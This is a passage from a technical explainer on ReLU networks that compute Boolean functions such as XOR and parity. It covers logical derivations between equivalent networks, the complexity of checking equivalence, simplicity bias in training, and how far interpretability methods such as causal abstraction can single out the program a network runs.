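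Each step of a derivation on these graphs applies an axiom to the formula at a single unit, collapses a layer by substituting its formulas into the next, or expands a unit's formula into an additional layer. The theorem guarantees a chain of formulas between two equivalent networks, but the intermediate steps need not correspond to networks. For example, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) and ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x) both compute the larger of x and y on the solid square. The derivation between them collapses the hidden layer and leaves a single unit labelled with a formula for the larger input. No ReLU or clipped unit can compute that formula, because its output would have to rise only with x in one region and only with y in another.

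### Which networks the theorems leave out

Non-degeneracy has four conditions. Each hidden unit must be positive somewhere on the solid cube and zero somewhere on it, no two units in a layer may have the same incoming weights and bias, and each unit must have a non-zero outgoing weight. These conditions exclude the following additions from the section on extra layers:

- dead units such as ReLU(x + y − 3), including the unit ReLU(−y) in a sign pair that carries y forward
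- duplicate units, whether they share the original weight or cancel each other
- units that no later unit uses
- always-active units whose output never reaches 0

Some padding still meets the conditions, as that section found for one padded version of A. A's hidden units are again h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1). The disguised layer with units ReLU(1 − h₂) and ReLU(2 − h₁) also meets the conditions, since both units are 0 at (1, 1). Raising the first bias from 1 to 2, and adjusting the output bias to compensate, would leave the layer equally redundant, but the network would be degenerate and fail the conditions because ReLU(2 − h₂) is at least 1 everywhere on the square.

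The exclusion costs less than it might seem to. Extraction also works on degenerate networks, and Chang's theorem applies to any two formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei themselves simplify the formula behind the dead branch from the section on extra layers:

(x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y))

The second half can be regrouped as (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which equals 0, so only x ⊙ y remains. The guarantee that construction returns a network unchanged does not hold for degenerate networks. For instance, construction merges duplicate units.

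The requirement that outputs stay between 0 and 1 is more restrictive for Boolean functions, because even the theorem about corners applies it to the whole solid cube. The previous section's example, ½ ReLU(2x + 2y + 3) − ⅔ ReLU(5x + 4y − 6) − 3/2, has the truth table of XOR but outputs 1.4 at (0.4, 1). It also has fractional weights and a unit that is always positive. The corner theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, although checking four outputs shows that it computes XOR. Scaling the output to fit the range wouldn't help, because the values at the corners would no longer be 0 and 1.

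Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026), use other logics to describe networks whose activations can be any real number, scaling the interval from −k to k down to the interval from 0 to 1. Some of these logics add a constant for every rational truth value. Their theorems compare which functions networks and formulas can express, up to this scaling, and don't cover rewriting one network into another.

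### Finding a derivation

Chang's theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but gives no method for finding one. In the Boolean case, one can always construct a derivation that passes through the full disjunctive normal form (DNF). Rewriting into this form always terminates, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which one applies the rules.

Nobody has a comparable set of rules for Łukasiewicz formulas. Standard forms exist, but the known methods build them from the function's linear pieces rather than by rewriting formulas, so they don't give a sequence of axioms to apply. If two formulas are equivalent, a computer can find a derivation by listing all derivations from the first formula until the second appears, but there is no useful limit on how long this takes. Zhang and Bölcskei leave finding a direct procedure as an open problem in every case except the Boolean one.

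Even in the Boolean case, derivations can be long. Two formulas F and G are equivalent exactly when "F XOR G" is never true, so deciding equivalence is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Here, that proof is an input where the formulas differ. A derivation proves that the answer is yes, and each step is easy to check. If every pair of equivalent formulas had a derivation of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

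### The cost of deciding equivalence

One can also compare two networks directly, without looking for a derivation. The difficulty depends on the number of layers and on which inputs the networks must agree on. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that deciding whether two networks agree on every real input takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers above one. The proof combines the two networks into one that outputs their difference, then considers whether that network always outputs 0.

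With one hidden layer, the difference is 0 everywhere only if the bends along every crease cancel and the remaining affine function is 0. For A and C, the difference is

ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(1 − x − y) − 1

The second and third units share the crease x + y = 1, and their bends cancel. The bend along x + y = 0 remains, so A and C differ on the plane. They still agree on the solid square because the line x + y = 0 touches it only at a corner.

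Surprisingly, the same task is hard if only the corners count. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network outputs 0 for every string of bits, even with only three hidden units. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. A version with biases shows the idea. Let s be the sum of the numbers whose bits are 1, and let T be half the total of all the numbers. The network

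ReLU(s − T + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − T) + ReLU(s − T − 1)

outputs 1 when s equals T and 0 when s is any other whole number. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, T is 3, and the inputs 110 and 001 both give 1. For 1, 2 and 5, T is 4, which no group adds up to, so the network outputs 0 at all eight corners. At (1, 1, 0.2), however, s is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the output is 1. The test for creases would quickly show that this network isn't 0 on the solid cube, but that doesn't settle its truth table. The partition problem is hard only for very large numbers, so the difficulty in this example comes from large weights. The paper's proof also covers deciding whether a network computes OR.

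Allowing a small error doesn't make deeper networks easy to compare. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two networks differ by at least ε somewhere in a shared set of inputs is NP-complete. Deciding whether they stay closer than ε throughout the set is therefore coNP-complete. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), the original argument that the problem belongs to NP has a gap, which can be repaired by guessing which units are active instead of an input. Linear programming can then find an input where the networks differ by at least ε, if one exists.

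Restrictions on the weights may help. The exact test for identifiable weights by Gegenfurtner and colleagues relies on a narrow first hidden layer and generic weights. They show that deciding equivalence is coNP-hard if the first hidden layer can be wider than the input, and that it is still coNP-hard with a narrow first layer if the weights need not be generic.

Having few inputs makes it much easier to check whether two networks agree at the corners, but helps less with checking the whole space. For ten bits, comparing truth tables takes 1,024 runs of each network, however large the networks are. For real inputs, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability, no algorithm can decide in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) whether a network with d inputs and two or more hidden layers ever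 outputs anything but 0. Here N is the number of bits needed to write the network down, ρ can be any function, and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Each additional real input can therefore make the running time grow faster with the size of the network, while each additional bit only doubles the number of corners to check.

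## Which of these networks training finds

Every Boolean function has infinitely many realisations, but some functions take up far more of weight space than others. If we draw a network's weights at random, some truth tables appear very often and others almost never. This imbalance helps explain which function a network learns from incomplete data, but not which realisation of that function training finds.

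### The share of a function

A function's share is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes it. A network counts as computing the function if its outputs are on the correct side of a threshold, because random weights almost never give exactly 0 and 1. For example, the five-parameter family of networks that compute XOR exactly has zero volume in the nine-dimensional parameter space.

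The smallest example has one input bit x, a weight w and a bias b, and outputs 1 when wx + b is positive. If we draw w and b independently from the same normal distribution centred on 0, every direction in the (w, b) plane is equally likely. The output at x = 0 is 1 when b > 0, and the output at x = 1 is 1 when w + b > 0. Both conditions hold in a wedge of 135°, so the network computes "always 1" with probability 3/8. The probability of "always 0" is the same. The functions x and NOT x each have a wedge of 45° and a probability of 1/8.

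With more bits, the shares become far more unequal. A single unit with seven input bits and no bias computes "always 0" when none of its weights is positive, which happens with probability 1/128. There are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits, about 3.4 × 10^38, so the average share is 2^−128.

### Random networks on seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew up to 10^10 random weight settings for ReLU networks with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, and counted how often each truth table appeared. The r-th most common table had a share of roughly 1/(89r) of the draws. If that pattern held for all 2^128 functions, the shares would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but 10^10 draws can directly show only about ten of them.

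The common tables were simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each table as a string of 128 bits and computed its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is based on how many new patterns appear as one reads the string from left to right. This is a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, which no algorithm can compute in general. The shares fitted a bound of the form

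P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the share of f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b don't depend on f. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. It implies that complex functions have small shares, but simple functions can have small shares too. XOR is simple, yet its share in a one-unit network is 0, because no such network computes it.

The 2018 experiments couldn't show that this bias makes trained networks generalise, that is, answer correctly on inputs outside their training data. Testing that requires changing the bias and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. Their networks also take seven bits, but have ten layers of width 40 and mostly use tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. They drew 10^8 weight settings from normal distributions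 with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8.

In these tanh networks, the bias towards simple functions weakens as σ grows. Large weights push tanh onto its flat parts, and after many layers similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. An appendix to the preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that all functions have equal shares in the limit of infinite width, depth and σ. In ReLU networks, σ barely affects the bias towards simple functions, possibly because of how these networks respond to rescaling. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by a positive number also multiplies its output by a positive number, so the output stays on the same side of 0.

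Mingard and colleagues then trained tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than networks with σ = 8. When the target was very complex, both did poorly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

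### Why a slightly weaker bias matters

Even at σ = 8, simple functions have much larger shares than complex ones. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest have shares about 10^25 times the average. Random weights still usually give complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each has a share proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give each level of complexity. The networks with σ = 1 come close to this.

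If the share falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the total share at complexity K grows as 2^(0.1K), so functions with K = 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as those with K = 20. A network with this weaker bias can easily fit its training data with a complex function that is wrong on other inputs.

### Comparing random and trained networks

Shares describe random weights, while training adjusts weights step by step. One way to connect the two is to draw random weight settings and keep only those that fit the training data. This rules out some functions but leaves the ratios between the remaining shares unchanged. In the one-bit case, suppose the only training example is x = 0 with output 1. "Always 1" and NOT x both fit, with shares of 3/8 and 1/8, so three quarters of the settings we keep compute "always 1".

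Mingard and colleagues used this idea to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total share of the functions at that level by an estimate of how likely the best of them were to fit the data. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random examples with a probability of about 0.9^64, or 0.1%. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points and training sets, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. The predicted and observed distributions of complexity were close for three target functions and several training set sizes, at both σ = 1 and σ = 8.

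This is good evidence that shares influence what training learns, but the comparison groups functions by complexity, so two methods can match on it and still tend to find different functions of equal complexity.

### Objections and replies

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic" and never changed their mind. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned much about magnets from the Ising model, which is also far simpler than real magnets. Their small network can compute all 2^128 functions, so it can overfit, which is the puzzle they wanted to explain. They also reported similar behaviour in a network with 128 input bits and in the limit of infinite width. The referee's objection is a fair warning about language models or image classifiers, but it is weak when the question is about small Boolean functions.

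Another referee asked whether the theory of infinitely wide networks had already solved the problem. Such networks behave like kernel methods, an older and better understood kind of learner, and researchers can calculate how well they generalise. The reply was that these calculations show how a learner's bias must match the target function, but not where the bias comes from or why it so often matches real data. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

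Some researchers attribute good generalisation to SGD itself. Mingard and colleagues reply in the preprint's appendix that kernel methods generalise nearly as well without SGD, and that using all the data at each step instead of small batches changes accuracy by only a few percentage points. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and expect these to matter in large models. Their causal evidence comes only from tanh networks, because the experiment varies the bias by changing σ, which barely affects the bias in ReLU networks. Changing σ also changes where training starts, which could affect the result separately from the bias.

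A bias toward simple functions cannot help with every target. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats chance when averaged over all possible target functions, so a learner that does well on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. According to the preprint, networks trained on parity can do worse than chance on the inputs left out of training. This is probably because flipping any single bit changes the parity, so a network that gives similar inputs the same answer will often be wrong. Yet a very short program can print parity's truth table, so parity is another function whose share is small for its complexity.

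The pattern is unlikely to result only from using Lempel–Ziv complexity as the measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's share also correlates with the size of its smallest Boolean expression and with how sensitive its output is to changes in the input, although the three measures don't always agree on individual functions.

### Free directions and volume

XOR's share in a network with two hidden units is a total over all its realisations, including A, B and C from the first section, so it can't show which of them training is more likely to find. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, can compare the regions around different solutions using the volume of weight space where the loss, a measure of error on the data, is below a small number ε.

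Suppose a network has D parameters, and that the zero-loss settings around some solution form a smooth family with k free directions. If the loss grows like the square of the distance from this family, a setting must stay within about √ε of it in each of the other D − k directions. As ε falls, the volume within a bounded region therefore shrinks like

ε^((D − k)/2)

The exponent is the solution's learning coefficient. It can be smaller than (D − k)/2 where families cross or the loss is unusually flat. A solution with more free directions has a smaller exponent and, once ε is small enough, a larger volume.

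The XOR networks have nine parameters. The loss is the sum of squared errors at the four corners. The table applies to typical members of each family.

| Family | Free directions | Volume shrinks like | Effect of a 100-fold cut in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | ε² | 10,000 times smaller |
| B | 6 | ε^1.5 | 1,000 times smaller |
| C | 6 | ε^1.5 | 1,000 times smaller |

For a small enough ε, networks like B and C therefore take up more room than networks like A. How small depends on constants that the exponents leave out. A hidden unit that stays off at all four corners adds four parameters and four free directions, so the exponent, which is the measure of complexity here, stays the same.

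Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which gives each weight setting a probability according to how well it fits the data. Among solutions that fit equally well, most of the probability gathers around those with the smallest learning coefficients as the data accumulate. Gradient training may have a similar preference, but this is a conjecture. The agreement Mingard and colleagues found supports it only indirectly, because they compared functions, not realisations.

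In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) measure functional dimension, the number of independent ways that changing the weights can change a network's outputs, on a fixed batch of inputs. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST, functional dimension fell during training, so the weights gained free directions. When they chose inputs to make it as large as possible, it stayed close to the number of parameters. Most of the new free directions therefore leave the outputs on the batch unchanged but change the function elsewhere. These measurements fit the conjecture, but they don't show that training reached those weights because their region was larger.

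### The starting point matters too

Training can also stop at different points along a family's free directions. For some of these directions, the initial weights determine the stopping point. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, some, but not all, symmetries of ReLU networks produce quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

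Rescaling gives a simple example. Let the network be q ReLU(wx), with w and q positive, and let the target be ReLU(x). Every pair with wq = 1 is a solution. Under gradient flow, w² − q² never changes, so training that starts at w = 2 and q = 1 keeps this difference at 3 and ends near w = 1.82 and q = 0.55. Training that starts at w = 1 and q = 2 ends near w = 0.55 and q = 1.82. Both trained networks compute the same function, and their weights differ only because they started at different points.

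Two quite different solutions sometimes have the same volume, so volume can't show which one training favors. If we write the input and output bits as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, XOR becomes −xy, which stays the same when we flip the signs of both x and the output. In a network with one hidden layer, these flips change only the signs of x's weights, the output weights and the final bias. They turn a network like B, whose units detect unequal bits, into one like C, whose units detect equal bits. If the starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the two kinds of network take up exactly the same volume. Gradient descent on the squared error at all four corners also takes mirror-image steps from mirror-image starting points, so it finds both kinds equally often.

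### Thirty networks trained on one task

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows how much solutions can vary in practice when training is repeated. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 networks to read six bits one at a time and, after each bit, output the parity of the bits read so far. These were gated recurrent networks, not ReLU networks. They carry hidden values from one step to the next, and learned gates control how much of each value they keep. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

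To find the units that carry the parity, He and colleagues gave a network two three-bit beginnings, a base and a donor. They replaced the values of some hidden units in the base run with those from the donor run, then let the network read a three-bit ending. The swap succeeded if the final output was the parity of the donor and the ending together. They calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 combinations of base, donor and ending, and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

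| Units in the smallest set | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

There are only 64 strings of six bits, so networks with 100% accuracy all have the same truth table. A bias towards simple functions can't explain why their smallest sets differ, because it doesn't by itself select among realisations of the same function. Training also didn't find the most compact solution imaginable. Running parity needs only one bit of memory, but no single unit carried it reliably in any of the 30 networks.

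The sizes depend partly on the 90% threshold, so a network in the first row may differ only slightly from one in the second. In ten of the recurrent networks, the size of the smallest set changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. He and colleagues also tested five copies of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed used for training. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, and the researchers swapped attention heads, the components that move information between words. Two heads were enough in all five models at a 90% threshold, but some models needed three at 95%.

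## Reading a program from the weights

The 30 parity networks in the previous section share one truth table but don't all carry the parity in the same number of units. Whether this makes them different programs depends on what counts as a program in a set of weights.

Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program. It likens the architecture to the processor, the activations to the memory, and a unit or a direction in activation space to a variable. A compiled program has no variable names, so anyone who wants to understand it must work out how the memory divides into variables and what each one stands for. A reader can learn little from a line such as "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y are, or from a weight without knowing what the activations on either side of it mean.

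Reading a program from the weights can be useful because a program is often far shorter than a list of everything it does. The AND of 100 bits has a truth table with 2^100 rows, but a single ReLU unit computes it. There are two separate problems, however. Many networks compute the same function, and many readings can fit the same network.

### The padding lemma

Just as one Boolean function has many ReLU networks, every computable function has infinitely many programs, and a mechanical procedure can produce more of them from any given one. This is the padding lemma of computability theory, which studies what programs can compute in principle. The proof adds instructions that never run. Dead units play the same role in a ReLU network, and identity layers resemble instructions that copy a value from one place to another.

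ReLU networks are easier to check than programs in general. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, and none can find all the instructions that never run in an arbitrary program. Algorithms can solve the corresponding problems for ReLU networks with rational weights, although they may take a very long time.

Even a single unit can be read in more than one way, a problem the lemma does not address. The unit ReLU(x + y) in XOR network A outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. One reader might call it "x OR y" with an oversized value at 11, and another might call it the number of ones in the input. Both descriptions fit the values. Olah suggests that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses it, so the choice between the two descriptions depends on the later weights.

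### Which inputs share a hidden state

Some differences between networks clearly don't change the program. Reordering units is like declaring variables in another order, and rescaling a unit is like storing a length in centimetres instead of metres. Networks A and B seem to differ more deeply. We can test this by running every input and grouping the inputs that produce the same hidden state, meaning the same values in all units of a hidden layer. Later layers receive only the hidden state, so they compute the same output for every input in a group.

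Another XOR network is useful for comparison:

D(x, y) = ReLU(x + 3y) − 2 ReLU(x + 2y − 1)

Its hidden values at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are (0, 0), (3, 1), (1, 0) and (4, 2), which give the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0. The last column of the table lists the functions a later layer could compute from the hidden state, leaving out constants and negations.

| Network | Groups of inputs | Recoverable functions |
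|---|---|---|
| A and C | {00}, {01, 10}, {11} | x AND y, x OR y, x XOR y |
| B | {00, 11}, {01}, {10} | x AND NOT y, y AND NOT x, x XOR y |
| D | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | every function of x and y |

"x AND y" is recoverable from A's hidden layer because it has the same value for every input within a group. B's hidden layer merges 00 with 11, where "x AND y" has different values, so the function can't be recovered from it. The only functions recoverable from both hidden layers are XOR, its negation and the constants.

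These are the only groupings possible in the first hidden layer of an XOR network, however wide the layer is. The only other grouping that keeps XOR's two outputs apart would merge 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. Every unit would then output some p at 00 and 11, and some q at 01 and 10. As shown in the first section, the unit's weighted sums satisfy t₀₀ + t₁₁ = t₀₁ + t₁₀. If p is positive, the left side is 2p, so the right side is also positive. Then q must be positive and the right side must be 2q, so p equals q. The same reasoning applies if q is positive. Every unit would therefore have the same output at all four corners, and the network couldn't compute XOR.

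Reordering, rescaling and invertible padding all leave the groups unchanged. In the padded version of A, the last hidden layer has the values (0, 0), (2, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 3) on inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so 01 and 10 still share a state even though neither unit computes AND any more. C's hidden layer is also an invertible affine function of A's on the solid square. If h₁ and h₂ are A's hidden units, C's are 1 − h₁ + h₂ and h₂.

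With more layers, the test gives a sequence of groupings. The table shows the results for the four networks for four-bit parity from the section on formulas.

| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 5 groups, by number of ones | none |
| One unit per true row | 9 groups: each odd row alone, all even rows together | none |
| Tree of XORs | 9 groups, by number of ones in each pair | 3 groups, by how many pairs are odd |
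| Repeated tent map | 5 groups, by number of ones | 3 groups: 0 or 4 ones, 1 or 3 ones, 2 ones |

The counting and tent networks compute the same function on the solid cube, but only the tent network has a layer that no longer distinguishes inputs with one 1 from inputs with three.

The test shows what information a layer carries, but not whether the network uses it. If we add the unit ReLU(x) to A with an outgoing weight of zero, the inputs 01 and 10 fall into separate groups, although the difference has no effect on the output. The test also requires exact equality, which is rare in trained networks. Changing A's first unit to ReLU(x + 1.001y) separates 01 from 10 by a thousandth, too little to matter unless a later weight is very large. Any practical version needs a tolerance, and the groups will depend on it.

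Finally, the test doesn't distinguish among recoverable functions. Olah objects to defining a feature as any function of the input, because arbitrary mixtures would then count as features too. He expects activation functions to favour single units over mixtures, which would help a reader choose. In a ReLU network, this can happen only where the ReLU changes its input, because in an always-active layer any invertible mixture of the units works equally well.

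### Swapping values to see what a network uses

A stronger test is to change the hidden values and observe the result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such interventions to define what it means for a network to run an algorithm. The definition requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and a matching map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network, running it and translating its state always gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running that.

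A variable can occupy several units. In one of their examples, a ReLU network with four inputs has the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the same pair as in network B. Together they represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂", which is true when the two units have the same value.

Network A shows what interventions add. Two formulas for XOR use OR and AND as intermediate values:

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

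(x OR y) XOR (x AND y)

The two formulas could disagree only if OR were 0 and AND were 1, which no input produces. But we can create that case by running A on 00 and replacing the value of its second unit with the value from a run on 11. The hidden state becomes (0, 1) and the output is −2. If outputs of at least ½ count as 1 and all others as 0, this output counts as 0, which matches "AND NOT" but not "XOR". The other swaps also match "AND NOT", so A runs the "AND NOT" formula and not the "XOR" one.

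Researchers usually score a reading by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For either unit of A, the incorrect formula fails on only one of the 16 combinations of inputs, so its IIA is 94%. The formula would pass the 90% threshold that He and colleagues used for their parity networks.

### How many readings fit one network

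Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether standard criteria single out one explanation. They trained small networks on Boolean gates such as AND, OR and XOR so that they could list every candidate explanation.

Their circuit-first search lists the subnetworks and runs each one with the rest of the network deleted. It keeps those that still give the right output on all the validation data. It then labels each unit in these circuits with a logic gate. A label is valid only if some boundary separates the activations that count as 0 from those that count as 1, and the label is consistent with the labels of the units that feed into that unit. This search doesn't swap any values.

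The algorithm-first search starts from a formula and maps its intermediate steps to groups of units. A mapping is valid only if its IIA is 100%. Méloux and colleagues also discard mappings that a more inclusive one covers.

The main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units. It contained 85 circuits that could each compute XOR on their own, with an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas, tried by hand, and found 159 valid mappings in total.

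An appendix describes a test of every formula up to depth 3 on another XOR network of the same shape. Formulas that differ only in the order of their terms were counted as one, which left 56, and four of these had valid mappings.

| Formula | Valid mappings |
|---|---|
| NOT (x AND y) AND (x OR y) | 2 |
| NOT ((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)) | 2 |
| NOT ((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)) AND (x OR y) | 4 |
| NOT (((x AND y) OR NOT (x OR y)) OR NOT (x OR y)) | 4 |

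Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that definition, these are 12 incompatible explanations, but they have a lot in common. The formulas at the top of the table are those of A and C, which De Morgan's laws convert into each other, and the two longer formulas only repeat a step. In all 12 mappings, the same first-layer unit carries AND or its negation, and one or both of the other two carry OR or its negation. None of the formulas contains "x AND NOT y", the intermediate value that B uses. So the search narrows down the intermediate values but leaves a choice of how to label them and where to locate them.

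The circuit-first search found 114,230 labellings in this second network, spread over 59 circuits. One circuit that the appendix lists in full shows where many of them come from. In half of its 24 labellings, one first-layer unit is NAND and another is NOR, and in the other half the two labels are swapped. Both units can take either label because their values are highest at 00, lowest at 11, and in between at 01 and 10. A boundary above the middle values gives NOR, and one below them gives NAND. Similarly, a boundary at ½ turns A's unit ReLU(x + y) into OR, and one at 1½ turns it into AND.

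Swaps can rule out some of these labels. If A's first unit stood for AND, its values at 00 and 01 would be interchangeable, since AND is 0 at both. But replacing its value at 01 with its value at 00 changes the output from 1 to 0. The counts from the circuit-first search are therefore so high largely because its criterion is lenient. The algorithm-first counts are harder to dismiss, because those mappings passed every swap.

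As the width of the two hidden layers rose from two to five units, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. These numbers exclude networks where the searches found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

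Training networks to a lower loss made little difference to the number of explanations. Training one network on several gates at once reduced that number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations can serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control a network's behaviour. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but make identical predictions. They doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit would be enough for readers who want a unique explanation, and ask why one extra unit should disqualify an entirely different explanation. For those readers, they suggest stricter forms of causal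 abstraction, which would have to account for all of a network's states and justify omitting any component.

### How free the map may be

Stricter causal tests help only if we limit the map from activations to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such limits, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. Under their definition, the map can first transform each layer by any invertible function, however complicated, and then assign variables to the transformed coordinates. A swap exchanges some of these coordinates and then reverses the transformation.

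The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is finite or countable, that no two inputs share a hidden state in any layer, and that every layer can produce every output. It also assumes that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and that it solves the task.

Network D, which gives each of the four inputs a different hidden state, shows how the proof can work. We take any algorithm for XOR with two intermediate variables and give each variable one coordinate, with a different value for each input. Swaps can then produce 16 pairs of coordinates, four of which correspond to the ordinary hidden states. For each of the other 12, we choose an unused point in the hidden plane where D's output, h₁ − 2h₂, matches the output the algorithm requires. Infinitely many points give either output, and some invertible function maps all 16 pairs to their points. The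 algorithm then predicts D's output correctly after every swap, but only because we chose the map to produce those outputs.

Restricting the map to linear functions changes the result. Consider the coordinates

a = 0.7h₁ − h₂

b = 0.3h₁ − h₂

whose sum is D's output. At 00, 01, 10 and 11, a is 0, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.8, while b is 0, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.8. If a stands for OR and b for AND, all 16 combinations are on the correct side of ½ for "(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)".

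No linear map does the same for B's formula, "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)". Suppose one did, with a standing for "x AND NOT y" and b for "y AND NOT x". Subscripts show the input a value comes from, and a + b is again D's output. Combining a₀₀ with b₁₀ must give less than ½. Since a₀₀ is 0 and b₁₀ is 1 − a₁₀, a₁₀ is greater than ½. Combining a₀₁ with b₀₀, which is also 0, must give less than ½ too, so a₀₁ is less than ½. The hidden state at 11 is twice the one at 01 minus twice the one at 10, so a₁₁ = 2a₀₁ − 2a₁₀. Since b₁₁ is −a₁₁, combining a₀₁ with b₁₁ gives 2a₁₀ − a₀₁, which is greater than ½, but the formula requires it to be less.

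| Maps allowed for network D | A's formula fits | B's formula fits |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per variable | No | No |
| Any invertible linear map | Yes | No |
| Any invertible map | Yes | Yes |

So the program that network D runs depends on which maps are allowed. Network A allows fewer programs because its hidden layer gives the inputs 01 and 10 the same values, so no map can recover "x AND NOT y" from it. Large models are unlikely to rule out programs this way. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the architecture behind language models, almost surely represent every input differently when their weights are random real numbers.

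Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and the name-completion task from the previous section. With non-linear maps, a simple algorithm for the task reached an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights. It also fitted trained models too small to learn the task. With linear maps, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

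This seems to favor linear maps. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree but say they can't justify the intuition formally, and they cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear encoding. Elsewhere, a researcher has to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

A better defence of causal abstraction is to require that a map work on inputs not used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues argue for studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, the IIA was low. The unrestricted map for D would do no better, because we chose its 12 extra points one at a time, so the twelfth can't be predicted from the other eleven. For small Boolean functions, this defence requires holding back some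 inputs or swaps, because a map fitted to all the swaps leaves none to predict.

Generalisation may still leave more than one possible set of variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes B₁, whether the first two of four bits are equal, and B₂, whether the last two are. Its output C is 1 when B₁ equals B₂. Another circuit stores B₁ and C instead, and copies C to the output. Each pair of variables determines the other, so the circuits translate exactly into each other. But changing B₁ alone in the first circuit corresponds to changing both B₁ and C in the second, so the circuits differ in which interventions count as basic.

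### Splitting the weights

Another approach, parameter decomposition, divides up the weights instead of the activations. It tries to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. In principle, this can separate two jobs that share a unit. In network A, for example, it could split the output weight −2 into −1 for completing the OR and −1 for subtracting AND.

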